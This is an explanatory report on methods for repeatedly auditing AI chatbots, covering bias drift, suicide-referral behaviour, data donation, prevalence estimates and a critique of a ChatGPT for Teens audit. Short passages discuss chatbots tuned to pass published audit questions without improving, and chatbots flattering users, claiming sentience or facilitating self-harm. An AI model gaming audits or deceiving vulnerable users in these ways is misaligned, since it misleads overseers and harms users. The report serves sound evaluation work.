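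In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long a finding lasts by running the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Language models had to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 invented profiles. Each model received each profile 25 times.

Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 could still be accessed the same way and under the same name a year later. In 2025, it offered founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. In 2026, the gap was €12,966, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared.

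Facchini used the October round to check whether such changes were noise. The elite advantage fell from 0.47 standard deviations in September 2025 to 0.37 a year later, and was 0.38 five weeks after that. It therefore changed about ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. The advantage for women changed no more over the year than over the five weeks, so that change could easily be chance. Taken together, the effects differed significantly between the two Septembers, but no single effect did under the strictest test.

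The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Every model favoured elite founders in every round, including the models that replaced retired ones. But when DeepSeek's model was replaced, the gap in how often the two groups were funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in how much funded founders received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have thought the bias had mostly gone.

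Repeating an audit can also show that a newer version behaves worse, or at least differently, in a way that single-reply tests miss. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, held in September 2026. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Nearly every chatbot recommended help in its first reply, but they differed greatly in how long they kept doing so. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always continued through all ten.

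The team tested two consecutive versions of five of the chatbots, and in all five the newer version stopped making referrals after fewer refusals. In OpenAI's two pairs, the number of refusals fell by about half. Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and ten identical referrals may not help anyone. But a company can't assume that a good result for the old version applies to the new one. The team ran these tests through the companies' APIs, not through their own apps.

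Asking the same questions again is not enough to measure a trend. In a 2025 study of suicide questions, ChatGPT directly answered high-risk ones 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to newer models in March 2026, 100 times each. The rate for high-risk questions was 48% on the websites and 80% through the APIs. These figures can't show whether chatbots became safer over the year, because the 2026 figures average five chatbots and the 2025 figure covers only ChatGPT. Even with one product and one interface, results can reverse within two months, as Kirgis and colleagues found with GPT-5.

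### Should auditors publish their test questions?

Cantor and colleagues took the 30 questions from their earlier work, but the questions are public, so other teams can repeat the test. Publishing the questions also lets readers judge whether a real person might ask them, and lets a company look for the failure and fix it. But a developer can also train a chatbot on those exact questions, so that it passes the next audit without becoming safer in general.

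*Beyond Simulations* (2026) compares Ash, a mental-health chatbot, with OpenAI's models on the same 30 questions. Some of its authors work for the company that makes Ash. Nothing suggests that the company trained Ash on the questions, but it could have, and an outsider who sees only the scores can't rule it out.

Companies may also improve their chatbots most on the subjects that attract attention. Northeastern University reports that ChatGPT has gained safeguards on suicide and self-harm, but that researchers found chatbots lacked similar protection for most other mental-health conditions, such as eating disorders and bipolar disorder. This difference suggests that auditors should keep adding new subjects, though it doesn't prove that companies train chatbots to pass audits, because lawsuits probably explain part of it.

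If auditors sealed every question, the company could call the questions unfair and nobody else could check. Auditors can get most of the benefits of both publishing and sealing if they write one large set, publish a random half, and keep the other half sealed. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally difficult. Suppose a chatbot later handles 95 of 100 published questions safely but only 70 of 100 sealed ones. That gap is about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance, so the developer has probably fixed the published wording rather than the underlying problem.

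The company receives the sealed questions as soon as the auditor uses them, so the auditor should publish the used ones after each round and write replacements. An outside body can hold a dated copy of the sealed half, which would prevent the auditor from secretly swapping in harder questions. A few questions should stay the same in every round so that readers can compare one year with the next, even though the company might train its chatbot on them.

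### What to record for a rerun

Facchini's first round shows how easily an audit's records can be incomplete. The code had saved every prompt, so the 2025 and 2026 prompts could be confirmed as identical, but it had not saved the model name returned with each reply. Billing records later supplied the missing names for three of the models. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough, so the code was the only remaining evidence of what the auditor had requested.

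The problem is common. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* cites a systematic review which found that studies of chatbots' health advice differed widely in how they reported model versions and dates. A checklist for such studies, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, now asks for these details. For a persona audit, the record should include:

- the product, the app, website or API the auditor used, and the model name on the menu and in the reply
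- the subscription plan, since free and paid users may get different models
- the date and time of every conversation, and the country it came from
- all settings, including memory, search, reasoning level and any instructions the auditor added
- the account's stated age and full history, or a statement that it was new
- the persona, the simulated user's model and instructions, and the rule for ending a conversation
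- full transcripts, including refusals, empty replies and failed attempts
- the judge model's exact version, instructions and scores, with a sample that people have also scored.

Changing the judge model can alter an audit's result as much as a change in the chatbot can. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 100 conversations in 2025. By 2026 its maker has retired it, and a new judge flags 30 of 100 new conversations. If the auditor kept the 2025 transcripts, the new judge can score them too. If it flags 29 of those, the chatbot has hardly changed and the new judge is stricter.

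Rescoring does not help when the judge also affects the conversation. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, a judge model checked after each reply whether the chatbot had recommended help, and the result determined what the user said next. A team using a different judge might get different conversations.

Transcripts also outlast the models. According to Facchini, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026. Anyone who now wants to check how the older model responded to a suicidal user has to rely on the transcripts Nepal and colleagues saved.

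### Many small rounds or one large study?

An auditor who can hold 1,200 conversations a year could hold them all in March or hold 100 every month. Suppose the chatbot fails in 10% of conversations until the end of September, when an update raises the rate to 30%. The March study would estimate the failure rate at 10%, give or take 2 points, which would be far too low from October onwards. Each monthly round would be less precise, but the 20-point jump would be more than three standard errors, so the auditor would probably notice it within weeks.

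Small rounds are bad at detecting small changes. A rise from 10% to 15% would be only about one standard error, and the auditor might need several months of results to be confident it was real. A sensible compromise is to run one large round as a baseline, then small monthly rounds, with a larger one whenever the company announces a new model or the results jump. Tests just before and after a known change, such as the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, are especially useful. The auditor should also run two rounds close together, as Facchini did, to learn how much the results vary when nothing appears to have changed.

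Companies give too little notice before retiring a model for yearly audits to be enough. Facchini found that companies promise between zero and six months' notice, and that OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months when their policies said six. But frequent audits are expensive. Bruns (2025), in *Auditing the Responses of Generative AI Chatbots to Conspiracist Questioning*, summarises a talk about an audit whose data were already a year old, and argues that academics can't do all the repeat audits themselves and need help from independent watchdogs.

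Companies sometimes dismiss a finding because it is old. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that when the non-profit Common Sense Media criticised how chatbots treat teenagers in mental distress, Meta replied that the test had taken place before "important updates to make AI safer for teens". That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the updates worked. It also doesn't change what the earlier version said to the teenagers who used it, which still matters to their families and to a court. An old finding also gives the next auditor a baseline, and if several companies' models shared the fault, the newest ones are worth checking for it. But it can't support a present-tense claim such as "Meta's chatbot encourages eating disorders". To make that claim, or to show that Meta has fixed the problem, someone has to run the same conversations again.

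## How can auditors learn how often real users are affected?

By rerunning a persona test, an auditor can learn whether a chatbot still fails, but not how many people the failure reaches. That also depends on how many real users are in the persona's situation:

share of users affected = share of users in the situation × chance of failure in that situation

In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million weekly users. In a given week, 0.2% of them talk to it about suicide, and it gives 5% of those people dangerous advice. That amounts to 1,000 people, or 0.01% of all users.

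The result depends heavily on both factors. Suppose the auditor knows only that between 0.05% and 0.5% of users talk about suicide, and that the chance of failure is between 1% and 10%. The number of people affected could be from 50 to 5,000. The auditor needs records of real use to narrow down the share of users who talk about suicide.

### What feed researchers learned from real viewers

Feed researchers often get such records through data donation, in which people give researchers their platform data. European law lets users request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and TikTok provides it through its app. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) built a website where people could upload this copy. The site removed private messages, phone numbers and similar details on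 the donor's device, then let the donor choose what else to hold back. Donors received $5 for their viewing history, $1 for most other types of record and $4 for a survey.

The team collected 9.2 million video views from 347 people and caught 31 attempts to donate the same data twice for extra money. To check for invented histories, the team looked up the videos and found at least 70% of those in every donation, a plausible share given how many videos disappear from TikTok. The donations also showed two things that a bot with a fixed script could not have revealed. Donors left 55% of videos unfinished, and the average number they watched per day roughly doubled after 80 days.

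*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used the first 1,000 videos of 220 of these donors to estimate how much of the feed was personalised. The researchers counted a video as personalised if it matched the donor's earlier behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos the donor had liked. A little over half of the videos met this test. But when the researchers shuffled videos among donors, about 20% still matched by coincidence, so they estimated the personalised share at 30% to 50%.

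If every personalised video matches and 20% of the others match by chance, the personalised share x satisfies x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5, so x is 37.5%, which is inside that range. The team also ran five bots that skipped, watched, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities. Only 31% of their videos matched, so an auditor using these bots would have seriously underestimated how much TikTok personalises real people's feeds.

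Donated records are weaker evidence of what causes personalisation. Donors with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, while those with the least personalised feeds liked 3%, and Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that liking and following are the main drivers. But their test for personalisation also used likes and follows, so some of the difference came from the test itself. The bot tests in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, which varied one action at a time, suggested that watching was the main driver instead.

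Browser plug-ins can also provide evidence from real users by recording what a platform shows them, including posts they scroll past. Clément Henin, a researcher on explaining algorithms, told AlgorithmWatch that plug-ins worsen selection bias because only people who are keen on auditing will install them. Plug-ins also miss what people see in phone apps, as did the desktop viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their YouTube bots.

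A platform can avoid relying on volunteers by running an experiment on its own users. In 2021 Twitter published a randomised experiment on several million people, according to AlgorithmWatch. It found that the timeline algorithm favoured right-wing parties in six countries, including the United States, Japan and France, but not in Germany. Because Twitter assigned real users at random, their own tastes can't explain the result. But the company chooses the question and decides whether to publish the answer. Twitter's finding is easier to believe than a flattering one would have been, because it was awkward for the company.

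### Who volunteers?

Donors can differ greatly from the people researchers set out to study. Zannettou and colleagues aimed Facebook advertisements at adults in the United States, but 52% of the donors who answered the survey were from Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there. Nine in ten were 34 or younger. All of them still used TikTok, so the study could not include anyone who had quit because the feed made them miserable.

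Chat histories are harder to obtain. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on an earlier study in which only 767 of 2,884 ChatGPT users (27%) finished and donated their history. Researchers also tend to select heavy users. The 300 people who donated histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify.

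*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a good way to study people who decline to donate their chats. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 237 of them also donated their chats through a browser extension. Because everyone had answered the survey, the researchers could compare donors with the rest. Donors had used the service for longer, disclosed more about themselves and reported lower well-being. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but this works only for traits the survey covered.

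The bias can go in either direction. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users (10%) have had a crisis and that 20% of the others donate. If the users who have had a crisis are keen to tell their story and 40% of them donate, they make up 18% of donors. If they are ashamed and only 10% donate, they make up 5%.

Chat logs can reveal what a survey misses. Only 11.8% of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of the people who donated chat logs had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Part of the gap arises because people can have such conversations without companionship being their main reason for using chatbots, and some of the chats were role-play.

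### Logs from people who were harmed

Some researchers start with people who say a chatbot harmed them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such people. They found participants through announcements, word of mouth, journalists and the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion.

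The team developed 28 labels for messages, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a Gemini model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

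The team selected people because something had gone wrong, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users become delusional. The study does show that such failures happen to real people, which a persona study can't show. Outsiders can inspect the labels and the software, but Moore and colleagues are withholding the full logs to protect the participants.

Auditors can also find cases through hospitals. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases involved people having their first psychotic episode. To know whether a first episode makes someone more vulnerable, auditors would also need the share of first episodes among all the centre's psychosis patients. If that share were 60%, the study's figure would be little evidence of greater vulnerability. Hospital records also leave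 out people who never seek treatment.

Public chat collections are much larger and easier to check. WildChat contains 4.8 million conversations from people who used a free chatbot and agreed to let researchers record them. Anyone can search it for suicidal messages and check someone else's count. But its roughly 2.6 million users had fewer than two conversations each on average, so it is a poor source on people who talk to a chatbot every night. People who know a conversation will be public may also hold back things they would tell ChatGPT.

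### What the companies count

AI companies can count cases across all their users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used an automated system to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About 0.076%, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude endorsed an elaborate story of persecution. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

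These figures are shares of conversations rather than people. They measure the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what someone believed or did afterwards. The paper describes groups of conversations but includes no raw user data, so outsiders can assess the definitions but not the counts.

Complaints would be a poor measure of how often users are affected. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. People may like a reply because it confirms a false belief.

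OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for users instead:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

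ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week. The yearly figure stays at 0.15% of users if these are the same people each week, but it could approach 8% if they are different people every week.

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these estimates a lot. A detector for something rare produces many false alarms even if it is very accurate. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are suicidal, and the detector finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That adds 999 false alarms, so more than half of the people it flags are not suicidal. A detector that looks only for explicit signs will also miss people who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

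Donated chats are unlikely to show how often real users are affected. If 0.15% of users are affected in a given week, a group of 300 donors would include, on average, less than one of them. Even if researchers searched 300 complete histories and found no cases, the true share could be as high as 1%.

The figures also omit the rate of poor replies, which auditors need to estimate how many users are affected. OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 cut this rate in real mental-health conversations by an estimated 65%, but that could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. On OpenAI's own test of difficult mental-health conversations, the new model gave satisfactory replies 92% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 8% by the 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania would not give the share of users affected, because OpenAI chose the test cases for how badly models handled them. The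 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the error rates do not represent average traffic, a limitation the test shares with an outside auditor's personas.

In October 2026 OpenAI said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). For every million teenage users, that could still mean almost 20,000 with very long sessions. Outsiders can't check these figures, and time spent is only a rough guide to harm.

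### Why people are less willing to donate chats

A chat history can be more sensitive than a TikTok viewing history, which is a list of links, because it may contain things the donor has never told anyone. It also contains details about other people. Zannettou's team could remove private messages automatically because TikTok stores them separately, but if a ChatGPT user describes a sister's miscarriage, that description is stored with the rest of the conversation. The sister never agreed to take part, and even if software deletes her name, neighbours might still recognise her from a phrase like "my sister, who runs the village pharmacy".

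Researchers are studying what supposedly anonymous chats reveal about people. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines health privacy using 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) uses chats, Google searches and YouTube histories donated by 212 Indian participants. Linked records like these could help researchers learn what someone did after a worrying chat, but they also make that person easier to identify.

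Privacy measures that protect donors from exposure can also prevent them from withdrawing their data if they change their minds. The consent form described in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) told donors that researchers could not delete their histories later, because nothing would link a history to its donor. As a compromise, researchers can give each donor a random code that only the donor keeps and can use to request deletion.

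Children usually need a parent's permission to donate their conversations. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 Character.AI conversations donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21, with parental consent and the young people's own agreement. A girl who has hidden a sexual role-play from her parents is unlikely to ask their permission to donate it, so this kind of study may miss the conversations that would worry parents most.

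Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may not be able to judge what donating their chat logs involves. Researchers should normally wait until the person has recovered, and ask again before using the most sensitive passages. Some people never get to decide whether to donate. Family members supplied some of the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, and one of the 19 users had died by suicide. A family may have good reasons to share such a log, but that isn't consent from the person who wrote it.

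Researchers could avoid collecting the text by giving donors a program that scans their chats on their own devices and sends back only counts. This would protect the sister in the earlier example, but nobody could check the program's results for mistakes. When Moore's team checked 133 messages that their model had marked as violent, they rejected the label on 51.

### Using real chats to correct simulated users

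Even a modest number of donated chats can improve persona audits by showing how real people write. *AutoSim* (2026) compares real users of a conversational search system, who wrote 12.8 words per message, with simulated ones, who wrote 37.5. A program trained to tell them apart scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Telling the simulator to be terse, or showing it real messages to imitate, never brought the score below 0.85, so an auditor can't assume that a simulator is realistic just because its messages got shorter.

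The problem also occurs outside search. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and finds a large gap. The simulators missed some things that real users do and added others that they don't. Combining two simulators with different strengths helped somewhat, which suggests that auditors should not use a single model to play every persona.

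For vulnerable users, an auditor could use donated logs in four steps:

1. **Divide the donors into two groups.** The auditor uses one group to adjust the simulator and keeps the other for checking it.
2. **Measure how the first group behaves.** Useful details include how long people take to mention their illness, how often they ignore a question and when they leave.
3. **Adjust the simulator and compare it with the second group.** If a program can still easily tell the two apart, the simulator needs more work.
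4. **Compare the chatbot's failures.** The auditor gives the chatbot the opening part of a real conversation and scores its next reply, then does the same with a simulated conversation on the same subject.

Suppose a chatbot fails in 12 of 100 real conversations and 24 of 100 simulated ones. The simulator has roughly doubled the failure rate, so the auditor should not use the 24% to calculate prevalence.

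Auditors could already use the logs from Moore's study to adjust their personas. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82 because some were extremely long. A ten-turn test, which has 20 messages, is therefore long enough to cover a typical conversation but only the beginning of the longest ones. All 19 users also expressed affection for the chatbot or romantic interest in it, so a simulated user who discusses a delusion in a businesslike way leaves out an important part of how these users behaved.

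Real conversations are only a partial substitute for a simulator. An auditor can replay one up to some point and test the next reply, but the person's next message responded to the original chatbot's reply. The transcript also contains the original chatbot's earlier replies. Most of the chats in Moore's study were with GPT-4o, and a newer model that receives pages of GPT-4o's flattery may continue in the same style. To check for this, the auditor can replay the conversation again with the flattering replies rewritten in a neutral tone.

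## How sound is a recent audit of ChatGPT for teenagers, and how could it be stronger?

Few auditors have chats donated by teenagers in crisis, so most still write the teenager's messages themselves. A prominent audit of this kind is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The American non-profit, which campaigns on children and technology, tested OpenAI's new mode for under-18s and concluded that they should stay off ChatGPT until OpenAI fixes it. OpenAI disputes the audit's methods.

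OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to someone aged 13 to 17, rather than a separate app or model. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm and violence, and now also about eating disorders. They can also set Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. OpenAI said the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

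### How the testers worked

The team tested ChatGPT from 13 July to 17 August, just before the new mode launched. It repeated the same prompts from 25 August to 28 September, after checking that its accounts had the mode. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period, through ordinary consumer accounts. These belonged to invented teenagers, some aged 13 with a linked parent and others aged 17 without one.

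Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 different mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers recorded whether each reply named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. A panel of four clinical experts scored the quality of the replies separately.

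The team tested what triggers a parental alert by opening more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linking each to a parent account the testers controlled. It used four personas: a suicidal 14-year-old, a 13-year-old who cut herself, a 17-year-old restricting her food and a 16-year-old who made herself vomit. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them contained explicit disclosures.

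The testers also checked whether ChatGPT could detect a child using an adult's account. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said that they were 13.

### What failed and what worked

The table shows how ChatGPT replied to the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

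| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The team's summary correctly says that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch (26%), but it had missed 23% before. With 201 replies in each period, that three-point change is less than one standard error. The evidence that ChatGPT named hotlines less often overall is stronger, but the direction of the change varied by topic. The hotline rate fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts.

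ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. The share of replies to these prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all to 13%. The earlier questions were often safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint. Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, going from an eighth-grade reading level to nearly a tenth-grade one.

The testers received four parental alerts, all from accounts they had used for the wider set of crisis prompts and none from the fresh accounts. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after it. The two later alerts arrived within an hour of testing on the subject. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute that ran the tests, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that age detection never moved an adult account into Teen mode,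 even though one reply began "At 13".

Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both periods. It generally withheld methods of self-harm and plans for restricting food, and the clinical reviewers judged much of its advice sound. When a 13-year-old persona described a stopped period and near-fainting, it treated the symptoms as dangerous and advised her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. Its boundaries were weaker when requests were less direct. For example, it declined a kiss but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as a partner would.

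### What OpenAI says the testers got wrong

An OpenAI spokesperson said the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice, according to Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*. The company's most serious objection concerns the alerts. While reviewing a draft of the report, OpenAI told the team that a parent's and teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before any alert can go out. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the parental controls were active.

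The testers could hardly have known this. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier version of its help page, says that alerts are on by default once accounts are linked and does not mention a delay. The current version, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, warns that it may take "up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent. Parents also need to know about the delay, since a parent who links accounts because of a frightening evening may assume that the alerts work that night.

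The team rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute that ran the tests, replied that several had passed the activation period "and still provided no notifications", according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). "Several" is too vague to settle the dispute, because the strength of the finding depends on how many accounts could have produced an alert.

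OpenAI also told Fried that age detection can take up to two weeks, because it weighs several signals instead of relying on what users write about their age. The test lasted one week, so it shows that a 13-year-old can spend seven days in the adult version, but not that the system would never have detected the user's age. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI had promised automatic placement for anyone the system estimates to be under 18 or who states an age from 13 to 17. A parent might reasonably think this includes a child who types "I'm 13".

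OpenAI says that while its system is still estimating a user's age, the user gets some extra content protections, though weaker ones than in Teen mode. This is consistent with *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), in which OpenAI promised a safer default when it is unsure of someone's age. The testers saw no change in safeguards. To find out whether the weaker protections were active, they would have to compare these accounts with ones whose adult age OpenAI had verified.

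On crisis referrals, OpenAI says its own larger data show more hotline resources appearing for under-18 users over the period. This could be true even if the audit is right. Suppose ChatGPT showed a hotline to 33 of 100 teenagers who needed one, and later to 46 of 200. The number of hotlines shown would rise by 39%, but the rate would fall from 33% to 23%. The number would also rise if ChatGPT offered hotlines to teenagers who did not need them. In the audit, it gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention-deficit disorder, although the experts thought none called for one. To answer the audit's finding, OpenAI would have to publish the share of serious disclosures that led ChatGPT to show a hotline.

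More data would not resolve the argument about Study Hours. A teenager can leave the tutoring mode by deleting "@study" from the message box, and when testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Common Sense Media counts this as a failed control, while OpenAI says it made the feature flexible on purpose. The report acknowledges that the help page describes the feature accurately. The testers showed that Study Hours would not stop a determined teenager, but not that the feature had malfunctioned.

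### Did the accounts behave like teenagers' accounts?

Some of the personas were very persistent. The 13-year-old who cut herself asked how to do it more deeply, then presented the question as a school project and then as one about sharpening kitchen knives. This persistence makes the result about alerts more convincing, because a system that misses an hour of explicit disclosures is unlikely to catch a hint. But these conversations provide little evidence about ordinary teenagers, who may mention feeling low once and change the subject.

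The larger set of crisis prompts came from an account with a history no real child would have. Before the launch, this account, registered to a 13-year-old, sent 990 prompts covering 13 conditions over several weeks, with memory on. Memory could also explain some of the apparent over-referral. If a user has already disclosed suicidal thoughts, giving a hotline in a later reply about attention problems may be sensible, even if the same reply would be excessive on a new account.

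To test age detection realistically, an account must look like a teenager's to the software. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals including the topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, their patterns of use and how long the account has existed. The testers covered the topics and used the accounts during and after school hours, but a week was too short to imitate months of use.

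OpenAI's age estimation took minors for adults 12% of the time, according to an internal figure from a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. If each of the five accounts had an independent 12% chance of being taken for an adult, this would happen to all five about once in 40,000 attempts, so ordinary error is a poor explanation. Either a week was too short, or the accounts did not resemble a child's closely enough for the software to detect, or the system misses far more than 12% of children like these.

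### Was Teen mode responsible for the changes?

Common Sense Media calls the launch a natural experiment, but acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. If so, hotline referrals might have fallen for adults as well. The testers could have checked by sending the same messages from adult twin accounts in the same weeks. The effect of the launch would then be:

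(teen rate after − teen rate before) − (adult rate after − adult rate before)

If the rate on adult accounts had fallen from 33% to 24%, teen mode would account for only one point of the ten-point drop on teenagers' accounts. If the adult rate had stayed at 33%, teen mode would account for the whole drop.

The testers also ran into one of OpenAI's own experiments. In the middle of a conversation about hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, ChatGPT told the user they were "giving feedback on a new version" and asked which of two replies was better. The report rightly objects to the interruption. The experiment also means that at least one supposed teenager received replies from a version that others may not have had.

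The explanation for the missing alerts has a similar weakness. The team infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. But the accounts with alerts had also sent far more crisis messages than the fresh ones and had probably been linked for longer. The two later alerts also came from a paid account, whereas all the fresh accounts were free.

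The difference might be due only to the number of messages sent. The accounts with alerts sent 792 prompts that the psychiatrists had flagged and received four alerts, or about one per 200 prompts. If every flagged prompt had a 0.5% chance of setting off an alert, whatever the account's history, and each of 12 fresh accounts sent 30 such prompts, the chance of no alerts would be 0.995³⁶⁰, or about 16%. That is unlikely but not surprising, so the difference could arise even if alerts don't depend on an account's history.

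The dates also don't fit the team's explanation well. The screenshot of the later suicide alert dates from 28 August, three days after the post-launch tests began. The eating-disorder alert dates from 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched that kind of alert on. Unless the testers had used the account before the launch, it had only a few days of history when the first alert came. Whatever the reason for a missing alert, the feature still failed, because a parent whose child has just disclosed a suicide plan needs to be alerted.

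### Deception and repeatability

The audit handles deception fairly well. The testers gave false ages, but they controlled the parents' accounts, so they alarmed no real parents. The deception mainly burdened OpenAI's reviewers, who presumably spent time on the four alerts and may have read other conversations that triggered no alert.

Common Sense Media also gave OpenAI a draft to review and corrected the draft where it agreed with the company, which is how the linking delay came to light. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, but OpenAI had no say over the conclusions. The audit gave OpenAI the worst of five possible ratings, even though a funder might make an auditor too lenient.

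Another team could repeat much of the work, because the report gives the testing dates, registered ages, subscription plans and main settings, and quotes many of the prompts. The team would have more trouble defining "after the launch", because OpenAI introduced the features gradually. Eating-disorder alerts started more than two weeks into the second testing period, so an eating-disorder conversation from early September could not have produced one.

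The team did not measure how often its scorers agreed. This omission matters little when scorers check whether a reply contains a hotline number, but more when they judge whether advice is clinically sound. Scorers might also have judged replies more harshly if they knew that a new product had written them. An auditor could hide the dates from scorers, though they would still recognize some of the replies from after the launch because those were shorter.

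### How many accounts and replies are enough?

A result of no alerts in 12 accounts does not show that the true alert rate is zero. If an alert has probability p on each account, the chance that all n accounts stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, using a 95% one-sided bound, is the one at which silence would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 accounts this gives about 22%. Twelve silent accounts are therefore strong evidence that the system misses most explicit first disclosures, but it could still catch anywhere from none to one in five.

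The calculation counts only accounts on which an alert was possible. If OpenAI's objection ruled out seven of the 12, the upper bound on the alert rate would be 45%, so the system would still miss more than half of such cases. If only two accounts remained, the bound would be 78%, and the test would show very little. To claim that alerts occur in less than 5% of such cases, an auditor would need 59 valid accounts with no alert on any of them.

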